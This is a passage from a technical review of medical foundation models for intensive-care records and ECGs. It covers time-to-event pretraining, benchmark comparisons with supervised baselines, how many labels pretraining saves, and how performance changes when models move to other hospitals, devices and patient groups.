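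Yèche, Burger and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction*, train the hazards by applying the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions to each hour. If the predicted hazards for the first three hours are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 and the event comes in the third hour, the loss is −log 0.98 − log 0.97 − log 0.05, or about 3.05. A patient who leaves the unit after two hours without an event has a censored record, which contributes only the first two terms. A classifier with a fixed three-hour window would have to discard this patient or assume that nothing happened after the transfer.

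The standard method assumes that leaving is unrelated to the event. This is doubtful in intensive care, where patients usually leave because they have improved. If the record doesn't fully capture that improvement, the model learns the later hazards from patients who were too ill to leave, and will overestimate the risk for those who left.

Training is also difficult because events are rare on this time scale. The median record has 50 steps in MIMIC-III (an older database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV) and 275 in HiRID, and at most one step is labeled positive. Yèche and colleagues found that their networks at first trained unstably and did worse than ordinary classifiers. They fixed this by starting each hazard at its average observed rate and ignoring everything beyond the horizon of interest. With these changes and some smoothing of the labels, the hazard models performed as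 well as the classifiers.

*MOTOR* (Steinberg, Fries and colleagues, 2024) had already used time-to-event prediction to pretrain a model on general hospital records and insurance claims. The model learned from up to 55 million patient records to predict when each of 8,192 medical codes would next appear. This worked 2.0% better on average than pretraining the model to predict the next code. MOTOR's tasks are to predict diseases such as pancreatic cancer and stroke, which may be years away. Each new task needs labelled examples to fit a new set of weights.

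### ICareFM and zero-shot queries

ICareFM applies time-to-event pretraining to intensive-care records. Burger, Chopard and colleagues posted a preview in August 2025 and the full preprint, *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, in April 2026. The training data cover 650,000 stays and more than 4,000 patient-years, with over a billion measurements from the US, several European countries and China. On average, a stay lasts a little over two days and has nearly 30 measurements an hour.

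*TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about another intensive-care model, describes ICareFM as predicting when a patient's measurements will cross physiological thresholds. Software can create such targets from unlabelled records without a doctor's help. It picks a moment in a stay, a variable and a threshold, such as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg, and searches forward for the first crossing. If the record ends before a crossing, the example is censored. Repeating this for many variables and thresholds produces a huge number of training examples.

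This kind of training allows zero-shot use on new tasks, because many clinical questions are about whether a measurement will cross a threshold. A doctor who wants the risk of low blood oxygen within six hours could set the threshold at 90% saturation and read off 1 − *S(6)* as the risk of falling below it, without a labelled set of low-oxygen patients.

The method is less suited to definitions that combine several conditions. Circulatory failure, for instance, is usually defined as raised lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, together with either low blood pressure or drugs to support it. If a patient has a 20% risk each of low blood pressure and raised lactate, the risk of both could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, depending on how often they occur together. The predicted hazard for raised lactate also depends partly on how likely staff are to order a lactate test.

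According to *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, ICareFM consistently outperforms conventional machine learning and recent foundation models, including at hospitals and on tasks that were not part of its training. Outsiders have had little opportunity to check this. Jagd and colleagues noted in 2025 that neither the model nor its code was open, and the project's page lists an easily downloadable version of the dataset as still in preparation.

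### Simulating the rest of a stay

TWICE makes zero-shot predictions by generating possible continuations of a patient's record. Lyu and colleagues convert each stay into a sequence of tokens. A heart-rate reading becomes two tokens, one for the variable and one for the value's decile, meaning which tenth of the training values it falls in. Other tokens record the gaps in time. The network has 79 million weights and learned to predict the next token in the records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. To estimate a risk, it generates 50 continuations of the patient's record. If hypotension occurs in 12 of the 50, the estimated risk is 24%.

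On 19 tasks at the same health system, TWICE had an average AUROC of 0.836 without using any task labels. Lyu and colleagues also trained 144 supervised configurations on those labels, and the best scored 0.834. TWICE was better at predicting the start of ventilation and low blood pressure but worse at predicting death, and its probabilities were less well calibrated.

Counting simulated futures is a noisy way to estimate small risks. With 50 futures, the lowest nonzero estimate is 2%, and an event with a true risk of 1% will appear in none of them about 60% of the time. Long stays are also a problem because generation stops after 8,192 tokens. In 28.5% of futures, generation reached this limit before the patient died or was discharged. This censoring skewed the completed futures toward patients who died or left soon. Doubling the limit from 4,096 tokens raised the AUROC for death in hospital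 by 0.032.

*EveryQuery*, by Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, pretrains a model to answer queries about a patient directly, without simulation. The model takes the patient's history and a query that specifies a medical code and a time window. The query resembles a threshold query, with a code in place of the threshold.

### Results at other hospitals

Zero-shot can mean a new task, a new hospital or both, and most of the evidence concerns new hospitals. Burger and colleagues' 2024 benchmark is a useful reference point because it tests ordinary supervised models on the harmonised data. LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, performed best overall. For kidney failure in eICU, its AUROC was 0.856 when trained on eICU and 0.822 when trained on all the other databases. The AUROC of a recurrent neural network, which processes the record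 hour by hour, fell further, from 0.837 to 0.775. Distance seems to matter too, as LightGBM's AUROC for rapid deterioration within 24 hours fell from 0.922 to 0.724 at a hospital in Zigong, China.

Lyu and colleagues tested TWICE on two other databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, without retraining it. Across the 17 tasks that they could score in all three databases, its AUROC fell from 0.830 in the original database to 0.737 in MIMIC-IV and 0.763 in eICU. The AUROC of their best supervised model fell from 0.829 to 0.741 and 0.734, respectively. The two models' scores dropped by about the same amount in MIMIC-IV, which suggests that most of the loss there comes from differences between the databases. Part of it may come from incomplete harmonisation, since Lyu and colleagues did not translate procedures or diagnoses into TWICE's codes. In eICU, however, TWICE's AUROC was 0.029 higher than the supervised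 model's.

PULSE-ICU lost more performance on data from other hospitals. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 18 tasks in MIMIC-IV, including predicting death, length of stay and the failure of particular organs, and it averaged an AUROC of about 0.87. Without further training, it averaged only about 0.65 on HiRID, eICU and an older public collection called PhysioNet 2012. This test was zero-shot only in the sense that the hospitals were new, because the model had already learned the tasks from MIMIC-IV's labels. The outside datasets each supplied between 34 and 47 of the 951 kinds of event used in pretraining. The number of events per stay also varied widely, averaging 3,471 in HiRID and 215 in eICU.

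Fine-tuning on local data raised the average AUROC by 0.20 to 0.25. With 1% of HiRID's labels, or at most about 300 stays, PULSE-ICU reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86. On every outside dataset except eICU, fine-tuning with 30% of the labels beat training the same network from scratch with all of them. Pretraining helped less on eICU, which has 127,549 stays. The fully fine-tuned model predicted death in the unit on that dataset with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with a published 0.857 for LightGBM.

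Results from the Bi-Axial Transformer, whose code is open, show more clearly how the benefit of pretraining depends on the number of labels. Jagd and colleagues pretrained the model on two databases, then fine-tuned it to predict death in the third. The table compares it with the same network trained from scratch. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, a measure more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when deaths are rare. Random guessing would score about the same as the fraction of patients who die, and a perfect model would score 1.

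| Held-out database | 1,000 labelled stays: pretrained / from scratch | 9,000 labelled stays: pretrained / from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.362 / 0.276 | 0.436 / 0.371 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.290 / 0.261 | 0.388 / 0.384 |
| eICU | 0.284 / 0.209 | 0.352 / 0.316 |

The eICU row is the most informative because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap in time and place, so some patients can appear in both, and a model pretrained on one has an advantage on the other. The gain from pretraining shrank from 0.075 to 0.036 on eICU as labels increased, and on MIMIC-IV it had almost vanished by 9,000 labels. A small hospital with a thousand labelled stays has the most to gain from pretraining, but a large one should at least compare the result with LightGBM, which Jagd and colleagues left out of their comparison.

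### Raw waveforms from the bedside monitor

Charts leave out most of what a bedside monitor measures. In *PhysioJEPA*, Fox, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the waveforms themselves, in 30-minute segments of ECG, PPG and arterial blood pressure. Like ECG-JEPA, the model learns to predict representations instead of raw values. Its training data covered 10.7 million minutes from 4,282 stays in MIMIC-III. That is only about 20 patient-years, or 0.5% of ICareFM's total, but each minute contains thousands of values.

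They then froze the encoder and used its representations to estimate the risk of hypotension over five minutes. PhysioJEPA had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.78 for a supervised convolutional network and 0.73 for ECG-JEPA. A self-supervised transformer that works on patches of the signal did better, at 0.87. At a second health system, PhysioJEPA's AUROC fell to 0.78, but it outperformed all the comparison models, including the patch-based transformer. Perhaps predicting representations led the encoder to drop details specific to the first hospital's monitors, although one outside test isn't enough to establish that.

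The task is also easier than it sounds because the input includes blood pressure. A patient whose pressure is just above the limit is far more likely to fall below it in the next five minutes than one whose pressure is well above it. Some of the 0.83 must therefore come from the current pressure, which a nurse can read from the monitor.

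## Measuring what pretraining adds on ECG tasks

A model's score depends on its network design, its pretraining and its labelled data. Researchers measure what pretraining adds by comparing the model with the best one they can build without pretraining. ECG models suit such tests because several teams have released model weights and many labelled ECG collections are public.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

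Both models need the same labelled recordings for training and the same patients for testing. No patient should appear in both sets, or a model can score well by recognising people. Public data don't always include enough information to check for this overlap. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2026) lists the number of patients as unknown for four of its 12 datasets, so outsiders cannot confirm that the training and test sets share no patients.

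The choice of baseline can determine whether pretraining appears to help. On EchoNext, a dataset that pairs ECGs with echocardiogram findings, ECGFounder had an AUROC of 0.817 after fine-tuning. The convolutional network it uses, Net1D, had 0.803 when trained from scratch. A different network, S4, had 0.819 with no pretraining and a fifteenth as many weights.

S4 is a state-space model. It reads the signal in order and carries forward a running summary, the state *h*, which it updates at each step *k* from the new input *u*:

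*h(k)* = A *h(k − 1)* + B *u(k)*

The network learns the matrices A and B, and another matrix turns the state into an output. This design lets the network retain information from much earlier in the input with little computation, which seems to suit heartbeats.

Researchers should report frozen and fine-tuned results separately, because the same models can rank differently in each setting. They should also plot performance with and without pretraining against the number of labels, since the gain from pretraining can shrink as labels are added, as it did for intensive-care records.

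### A small model among the leaders

Al-Masud and colleagues compared eight foundation models on 26 tasks with 1,650 outputs. The tasks include diagnosis in adults and children, echocardiogram findings, discharge diagnoses, deterioration, and patient characteristics such as age and laboratory values. Seven of the models came from other teams, and the eighth, ECG-CPC, is their own. It has only 3.8 million weights, mostly in S4 layers. They pretrained it for three weeks on a single graphics processor using contrastive predictive coding (CPC), in which the network uses the signal so far to pick out the true representations of the next 14 steps from a set of false ones.

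The table gives AUROCs after fine-tuning, with the number of weights in millions.

| Task | ECG-CPC (3.8) | ECGFounder (33.8) | ECG-JEPA (87.2) | HuBERT-ECG (97.2) | S4 from scratch (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, 71 labels | 0.949 | 0.934 | 0.940 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| CPSC-Extra, 33 diagnoses | 0.898 | 0.906 | 0.897 | 0.876 | 0.852 |
| Children's ECGs | 0.892 | 0.898 | 0.911 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
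| Echocardiogram findings | 0.831 | 0.817 | 0.817 | 0.792 | 0.819 |
| Cardiac discharge diagnoses | 0.781 | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.719 | 0.780 |
| Clinical deterioration | 0.764 | 0.717 | 0.747 | 0.664 | 0.756 |

ECG-CPC led in five of the seven task categories, so model size doesn't explain the differences in performance. Although it has few weights, it was trained on the same 10.7 million ECGs as ECGFounder. Its advantage over S4 is modest, at 0.012 for echocardiogram findings and 0.001 for cardiac discharge diagnoses. On the acute-care tasks, no foundation model beat S4 by a statistically significant margin.

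The largest gain over S4 in the table is on CPSC-Extra, which has just 3,441 recordings. Part of even this gain may be due to the S4 baseline rather than to pretraining. In *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models*, a later study from the same group, a six-layer S4 trained from scratch scored 0.888 on this dataset, and a wider version scored 0.861. If similar networks can differ by that much, a gap of 0.01 should be confirmed with repeated training runs. The benchmark's confidence intervals account for the choice of test recordings but not for random variation between training runs.

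Freezing the encoders changed the ranking. On PTB-XL's 71 labels, ECG-CPC did best after fine-tuning, scoring 0.949 to ECGFounder's 0.934. With a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, it scored 0.904 to ECGFounder's 0.931, so someone using only linear probes would have rejected it. ECG-CPC learns to describe moments in a recording, and its pretraining doesn't encourage a good summary of all ten seconds. A small attention layer that learns which moments to weight raised its frozen score to 0.931.

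Al-Masud and colleagues concluded in their conference slides that no frozen model beat S4. Their paper reports exceptions, such as frozen ECGFounder's score of 0.907 on CPSC-Extra. On most tasks beyond ECG diagnosis, however, S4 trained from scratch did at least as well as any frozen encoder.

### How many labels pretraining saves

To measure the saving, Al-Masud and colleagues fine-tuned three foundation models on ever smaller parts of EchoNext, down to 1/128 of the data. They then fitted a curve to each model's error, defined as 1 minus the AUROC, for *N* labelled ECGs:

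error = C × N^(−a) + L0

The exponent *a* sets how quickly the error falls as labels accumulate, and L0 is the error that would remain with unlimited labels. For S4 the fit gave C = 0.677, a = 0.206 and L0 = 0.089. With 1,000 labelled ECGs, its predicted error is:

0.677 × 1000^(−0.206) + 0.089 = 0.163 + 0.089 = 0.252

For ECG-CPC, C is 0.463, a is 0.104 and L0 is practically zero. Setting its error equal to 0.252 and solving for *N* gives:

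N = (0.463 / 0.252)^(1/0.104) ≈ 350

So ECG-CPC needs about 350 labelled ECGs to match what S4 achieves with 1,000, a saving of nearly three times.

The reduction reported in the paper's abstract, 3.3 to 9 times fewer labels than S4, applies when S4 is trained on only 250 labelled ECGs. The factor is then 3.3 for ECGFounder, 4.8 for ECG-CPC and 9 for ECG-JEPA. With 2,000 labels, the factors fall to between 1.6 and 2.5. The ninefold figure implies that ECG-JEPA would match S4 with about 27 labelled ECGs. This is an extrapolation from the fitted curves, because EchoNext has 82,543 recordings and the smallest training subset must have held roughly 600.

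The fits also allow a cleaner comparison between ECG-CPC and the same network without pretraining. In that comparison, pretraining reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about 2.5 at 250 labels and 2.7 at 2,000. The reduction is larger against S4 partly because S4 performs poorly with very few labels, which has nothing to do with pretraining.

### Network design, pretraining task and data scale

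The eight models in the benchmark differ in design, data and pretraining task simultaneously, so their scores can't show which of these mattered. *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* separates them by combining five pretraining tasks with three networks. The tasks are CPC, JEPA, a revised HuBERT called HuBERT++, and two methods from other fields, data2vec and DinoSR, which like JEPA use a slow-moving copy of the network to set the targets. These are the AUROCs on PTB-XL's 71 labels after pretraining on 753,000 ECGs:

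| Pretraining task | S4 | Transformer | Net1D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPC | 0.943 | 0.907 | 0.902 |
| JEPA | 0.943 | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| HuBERT++ | 0.939 | 0.904 | 0.905 |
| DinoSR | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.920 |
| data2vec | 0.924 | 0.905 | 0.925 |

Changing the network usually made more difference than changing the task. S4 beat the transformer with every task, by 0.019 to 0.036. However, the test somewhat favoured S4, because all three networks trained at a learning rate of 0.003, which the researchers had chosen in trials with S4, and transformers often need a lower rate. Careful tuning might narrow the gap.

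CPC had the best results overall, with JEPA close behind. CPC may do well because it draws its false candidates from the same recording as the true one, so recognising the patient or the ECG machine doesn't help the network tell them apart. The bottom of the ranking is less reliable because data2vec and DinoSR have identical scores to three decimals on all 15 diagnosis and echocardiogram tests in the final results, which looks like a copying error.

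More pretraining data helped up to a point. With CPC, increasing the data from 106,000 to 753,000 ECGs raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.943 on PTB-XL and from 0.826 to 0.832 on EchoNext. Increasing it to 11 million ECGs changed little, with AUROCs of 0.945 and 0.832. The researchers, however, describe the improvements up to 11 million as meaningful for most pretraining tasks. They also note that the pretraining loss kept falling, by about 40% over that last step according to their fitted curve. Evidently, a network can get much better at its pretraining task while its diagnoses hardly improve. The largest run made only half as many passes over its data, which may have slightly limited its performance.

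### Frozen encoders and atrial fibrillation

Both studies come from one group in Oldenburg, Germany, which also developed ECG-CPC. Two benchmarks by other teams offer a partial check, though neither includes ECG-CPC.

In *FOUND-AF*, Taleshinosrati, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine frozen encoders from five model families could distinguish atrial fibrillation from normal rhythm in ten-second, single-lead ECGs. They cut 7,308 recordings from four public datasets into nearly two million overlapping windows and trained the same kind of boosted-tree classifier on each encoder's output. ECGFounder scored highest on all four datasets, with F1 scores from 0.928 to 0.995. ECG-JEPA scored 0.894 to 0.992. The large HuBERT-ECG scored 0.638 to 0.883, lower than the medium-sized version on every dataset.

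ECGFounder probably leads here because the diagnoses used in its pretraining almost certainly include atrial fibrillation. Its lead is therefore compatible with its weaker results on deterioration and discharge diagnoses in the Oldenburg benchmark.

*FOUND-AF* ranks the encoders but can't show what pretraining adds, because it didn't test a network trained from scratch in the same way. The closest substitute is its list of published results, which includes a 2022 method that fed a histogram of the intervals between heartbeats to a classical classifier. Its accuracy was 98.4% on AFDB, compared with 98.3% for ECGFounder, and 98.4% on LTAFDB, compared with 95.5%; these are two of the four datasets. The older method used a different validation scheme and 30 intervals, which take longer than ten seconds. Irregular timing is one of the main signs of atrial fibrillation, but a foundation model should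 still outperform a method that measures little else.

The figure of two million windows also overstates the size of the test. AFDB supplied 168,645 windows from only 23 recordings. ECGFounder's F1 on AFDB was 0.064 higher than ECG-JEPA's, but the difference was not statistically significant when Taleshinosrati and colleagues resampled whole recordings. They split the data by recording, so a patient with several recordings could appear in both the training and test sets.

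*Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers six frozen encoders and four datasets from Europe, the Americas and Asia. For atrial fibrillation in CODE-15%, ECGFounder's median F1 was 0.97 with fewer than 500 labelled ECGs and 0.96 with more than 5,000, so extra labels did not improve it. For conduction disturbances in PTB-XL, a broader category, extra labels raised its median F1 from 0.81 to 0.87.

As in the other benchmarks, frozen HuBERT-ECG is weak in this one, and its larger versions are no better. ECG-JEPA's F1 for atrial fibrillation was only 0.63 to 0.77, which seems to conflict with the other results, but two research teams gave that name to different models. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* tests Weimann and Conrad's model, whereas the Oldenburg group tested Kim's. Taleshinosrati and colleagues also cite Kim, but they list ten pretraining datasets where the Oldenburg group lists three, so it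 isn't certain which model they used.

The disagreement about ECG-FM is harder to explain. In *Looking Beyond Accuracy*, it was second only to ECGFounder and well ahead of HuBERT-ECG, but in the Oldenburg benchmark, ECG-FM and HuBERT-ECG had almost the same frozen score on PTB-XL, 0.884 and 0.883. A ranking of frozen encoders depends partly on the classifier and on how the encoder's output is condensed, and the two studies differed in both. One condensed the output by taking the maximum or last value of each number across the recording, and the other used a trained attention layer.

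### Similar scores from different representations

Two encoders can perform equally well but represent patients differently. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares encoders by checking whether the same recordings have similar representations in each. Comparing the representations number by number is useless, because the 40th number in one has no relation to the 40th in the other.

For the same *n* recordings, software builds an *n*-by-*n* table of similarities for each encoder. It then centres each table, so that every row and column averages zero. With the centred tables K and L, the formula is:

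CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)² )

The sums run over all pairs of recordings. A value of 1 means the two patterns of similarity match, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

Al-Masud and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare four encoders' representations of 2,500 PTB-XL samples. ECGFounder's representation differed strongly from the other three, although its scores on adult ECGs were close to those of ECG-JEPA and ECG-CPC. ECG-JEPA and ST-MEM had very similar representations, which the researchers attribute to both being transformers, but another possible cause is that both were trained on the same 174,000 ECGs. ECG-JEPA still scored higher on PTB-XL after fine-tuning, at 0.940 compared with 0.908 for ST-MEM. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two models represent patients alike, and vice versa.

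A weakness of the CKA analysis is that the researchers report results for only one width of the Gaussian function they used to measure similarity. The width determines how close two recordings must be to count as alike. If it is too narrow, every recording resembles only itself and any two encoders seem to agree.

CKA also doesn't show what the encoders represent. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* partly addresses this by examining each recording's ten nearest neighbours in the representation. In the atrial fibrillation data, the score for neighbours sharing a diagnosis was 0.88 for ECGFounder, 0.65 for the large HuBERT-ECG and 0.57 for Weimann and Conrad's ECG-JEPA. The scores for neighbours coming from the same dataset were 0.72, 0.90 and 1.00, respectively. That ECG-JEPA therefore grouped ECGs almost perfectly by dataset and hardly at all by diagnosis. Even ECGFounder's 0.72 is far above the one-third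 expected by chance if the three datasets contributed equally. Some separation is unavoidable because populations and equipment differ between datasets, but a classifier could learn to use it as a shortcut.

### What benchmark scores leave out

Rare conditions get little attention. The label-saving experiment used only findings with more than 10,000 positive ECGs, although rare diseases are the usual reason given for saving labels. A model with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. When Al-Masud and colleagues set ECG-CPC's thresholds to catch 80% of cases of each PTB-XL label, the model correctly ruled out the condition in an average of 92.9% of the ECGs without it. If a condition with those figures affected 10 people in 1,000, the model would find eight of them and raise about 70 false alarms. ECG-CPC's average F1 at these thresholds was 0.34, despite an AUROC of 0.949.

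*FOUND-AF* includes only atrial fibrillation, the related atrial flutter and normal rhythm. This makes false alarms less likely than in a clinic, where many would come from other irregular rhythms.

A model can score well on some labels without detecting the condition they describe. In the Oldenburg benchmark, ECG-CPC predicted the discharge code for the driver of a construction vehicle injured in an accident with an AUROC of 0.913. An ECG does not show what a patient was driving, but the model can infer sex from it with an AUROC of 0.933 and age to within about eight years on average, and the injured drivers were probably younger and more often male than other emergency patients. Information about age and sex could also account for part of the model's score on many diseases.

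Other labels in the benchmark are waveform measurements, such as QRS duration, made by the ECG machine's software. A model that measured the QRS complex more accurately than the machine would therefore be penalized for the difference.

The last problem is overlap between pretraining and test data. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* acknowledges that some of its encoders had been pretrained on its test datasets. Kim's ECG-JEPA had also been pretrained on three of the Oldenburg group's datasets. Such exposure can help even without labels. *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* reports that continuing CPC pretraining on each test collection's own recordings before fine-tuning raised 9 of 11 AUROCs by 0.003 to 0.014. These gains are as large as many of the gaps between the leading models.

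## Testing the model on other hospitals, devices and patient groups

Most benchmark scores come from testing a model on patients from the same datasets that supplied its training labels. A hospital that adopts the model has its own patients, machines and routines. Any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift, and the right test and fix depend on what has changed.

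### What can change

| What differs | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | A model trained on adults scores children, whose normal heart rates are higher | Score each age group and diagnosis separately |
| Equipment or sampling rate | A model trained on 12-lead ECGs receives one lead from a handheld recorder | Record the same patients on both devices, or convert stored recordings to the new format |
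| Clinical practice | One unit measures lactate in almost everyone, another mainly on suspicion | Compare how often each variable is missing, then retest without information about what staff measured |
| Disease frequency | Six times as many inpatients die at one hospital as at another | Compare the average forecast with the observed rate |

Usually several of these change at once. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, moved a model of general hospital records from Stanford to a children's hospital in Toronto and to the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. About 0.6% of the Toronto inpatients died in hospital, compared with 3.6% in Boston. If that were the only difference, one line of arithmetic would adapt a Boston model's forecasts to Toronto:

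new odds = old odds × (odds of death in Toronto / odds of death in Boston)

The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a forecast of 20% has odds of 0.25. The ratio in brackets is about 0.16, which gives new odds of 0.04 and a corrected forecast of 3.9%. Every forecast falls, but the ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same. The formula assumes that patients who die at one hospital resemble those who die at the other, and that the same is true of survivors. That is false here, since the median age was 7 in Toronto and 56 in Boston.

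Differences in clinical practice are harder to spot because they change what a measurement means. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, compared MIMIC-IV, which comes from Boston, with records of 25,062 patients from a university hospital in Dresden, Germany. Lactate was missing for 40% of the Boston patients and 0.3% of the Dresden patients, while respiratory rate was missing for 0.2% in Boston and 42% in Dresden. The average recorded lactate was 2.16 in Boston and 1.48 in Dresden. The Boston patients may have been sicker, but the same gap would appear if their doctors ordered the test mainly when they were worried about a patient.

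The ranges of the 28 variables overlapped by more than 90%, which Bohlen and colleagues describe as a generally promising sign for transfer. Models trained locally still tended to outperform those trained elsewhere when there was enough local data. Boosted trees and neural networks lost more performance when transferred than simpler models such as logistic regression did.

### Coarser measurements and younger patients

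Many hospitals have no continuous monitoring, so nurses write down vital signs every half hour or hour. In *Generalizing intensive care AI across time scales in resource-limited settings*, Devadiga, Singh and colleagues tested whether a model can handle such infrequent readings. Their dataset, SafeICU, comes from an eight-bed children's unit in New Delhi, where monitors stored a reading every 15 seconds. They reduced the data to one value every five minutes and pretrained transformers on 144,271 patient-hours from 984 stays. The transformers had to identify hidden values of heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and arterial pressure.

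They then tested the model on coarser data without retraining it. On hourly heart rates, its median accuracy on hidden values was 58%, compared with 53% for a model trained on hourly data. A classifier that used the model's frozen representations to predict shock up to eight hours ahead had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.88 on data at intervals of 10 to 60 minutes.

However, each simulated hourly value was the median of up to 240 readings, which is much steadier than the single number a nurse writes on a chart. Devadiga and colleagues also defined shock by the ratio of heart rate to systolic blood pressure, and the model receives heart rate and blood pressure as inputs. The results show that the model tolerates lower resolution, but a hospital without continuous monitors would be a harder test.

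Models transferred better from children to adults than from adults to children. At five-minute resolution, the model trained on children reached an accuracy of 0.87 on adults, as good as a model trained on adults. The adult model reached only 0.74 on children. One possible reason is that normal values vary so much during childhood that the children's data cover most of the adult range, while the adults' data don't cover most of the children's range. This comparison covers only the pretraining task. For shock in adults, the researchers used representations learned from adults.

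### Repairs, from cheapest to most expensive

The cheapest repair is recalibration, which leaves the network unchanged and corrects only its probabilities. A common method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds(corrected *p*) = a + b × log-odds(*p*)

Changing only the intercept, *a*, moves every forecast up or down together, which helps when the disease is more or less common than in the training data. *Development and validation of the predictive risk of death model* began with this step for a mortality score that ranked Japanese intensive-care patients well but predicted too many deaths. Platt scaling also fits the slope, *b*, which spreads out forecasts that are too close together or pulls in those that are too extreme. If *b* is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so recalibration can't fix a poor ranking.

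In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network on MIMIC-IV to predict death using the last 48 hours of a stay. Without any adaptation, its AUROC was 0.868 in Bern and 0.834 on eICU, but 0.489 in Amsterdam, which is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning only the final layers on Amsterdam's data raised it to 0.926, and fine-tuning the whole network raised it to 0.974. A new network trained only on Amsterdam's data had a median of 0.963, so most of the improvement came from the local data. Starting from the MIMIC-IV weights did make training more reliable, as one in every four or five runs from scratch on the other three databases largely failed to learn.

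These AUROCs overstate how well the models perform, because survivors are usually recovering in the last 48 hours of their stay and are therefore easier to distinguish from patients who die. For predictions made a day earlier, the fine-tuned models scored between 0.82 and 0.91. Pardo and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in performance in Amsterdam to real differences in patients and measurement practice. But they also cite another team's model that reached about 0.87 on the same database when applied unchanged, so something specific to their network or its inputs probably contributed.

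Even after fine-tuning, the mortality forecasts needed recalibration, with a calibration slope (b) of about 3. Where the model put one patient's odds of death at 2.7 times another's, the recalibrated ratio was about 20.

Weights from another hospital's model are less useful when the outcome depends on local practice. The same team's model for discharge within 48 hours had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.65 at other hospitals, compared with 0.72 at its own, and starting from its weights was not consistently better than training a new model. Discharge timing depends partly on free beds and hospital policy, and training data from Boston contain no information about either in Amsterdam.

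*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, published in April 2026, reports less favourable results for fine-tuning. Its model uses the measurements and the pattern of what staff recorded to predict which sepsis patients will die in hospital after their first 72 hours in intensive care. The table gives AUROCs, shown as a range where the transferred models came from two different databases.

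| Tested on | Trained from scratch there | Transferred unchanged | Transferred and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.886 | 0.841–0.846 | 0.853–0.864 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.879 | 0.847–0.851 | 0.857–0.872 |
| eICU | 0.862 | 0.839–0.844 | 0.847–0.857 |

Models trained from scratch scored higher than models pretrained on other hospitals' data in every comparison. Such pretraining tends to help most when labels are scarce, and they were not scarce here, since each database has between 15,000 and 33,000 stays. Clinical notes may explain part of the gap, because nursing notes were available at 94% of the time steps in MIMIC-III, while the eICU data contained no text. A model trained on MIMIC-III without notes scored 0.857, only slightly higher than the eICU model after fine-tuning, which scored 0.853.

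A second test within eICU suggests that using a model at a new hospital does not necessarily reduce its performance. The researchers trained the model on 146 centres and tested it on 62 others, and the average AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.862 from an ordinary split. Performance fell more when a model was moved between databases, even between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, which come from the same Boston hospital. Differences in how databases record care may affect performance as much as differences between patients.

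If a hospital has many records but few labels, it can continue the self-supervised pretraining on its own data. Guo and colleagues did this with the Stanford model. The model's average AUROC over eight tasks rose from 0.880 to 0.901 in Toronto and from 0.828 to 0.848 in Boston. Boosted trees trained locally scored 0.855 in Toronto and 0.807 in Boston. Continued pretraining on 10% of the Toronto records or 40% of the Boston records matched a foundation model pretrained on all of the local data.

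Full retraining takes the most work, but sometimes it is the only option that restores a model's ability to rank patients by risk. *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts death in hospital among intensive-care patients aged 65 or over. Its AUROC was between 0.804 and 0.864 at US and Austrian centres, but fell to 0.753 in South Korea and 0.698 in China. Retraining raised the last two figures by 0.066 and 0.076. The Chinese result, about 0.774, was still below the lowest US or Austrian result, perhaps because the inputs predict death less well there or because the site had too little data. Recalibration improved the predicted probabilities across the centres.

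Retraining can also make a model worse once staff act on its forecasts. HealthDay (2023) reported a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, based on 130,000 critical-care admissions, in which a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining. This can happen when doctors save patients the model flagged, because the same warning signs are then linked to survival in the new training data.

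### Shortcuts

A model can also fail at a new hospital because it learned a shortcut instead of learning to detect the disease. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease itself. In medical imaging, *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes how each hospital's scanners can give its images a distinctive style. If one hospital specialises in cancer, recognising its style helps a model predict cancer. Signs of treatment can also be shortcuts. For example, a chest X-ray may show the tube that doctors inserted to treat a collapsed lung.

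ECG filters can also let a model estimate risk from the hospital where a recording was made. Suppose hospital A is a heart centre where 400 of 1,000 patients have a certain disease, and its ECG machines remove all frequencies above 40 Hz. Hospital B is a general clinic where 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and its machines keep frequencies up to 150 Hz. A model that checks only whether a recording contains frequencies above 40 Hz would give every patient at A a risk of 40% and every patient at B a risk of 5%.

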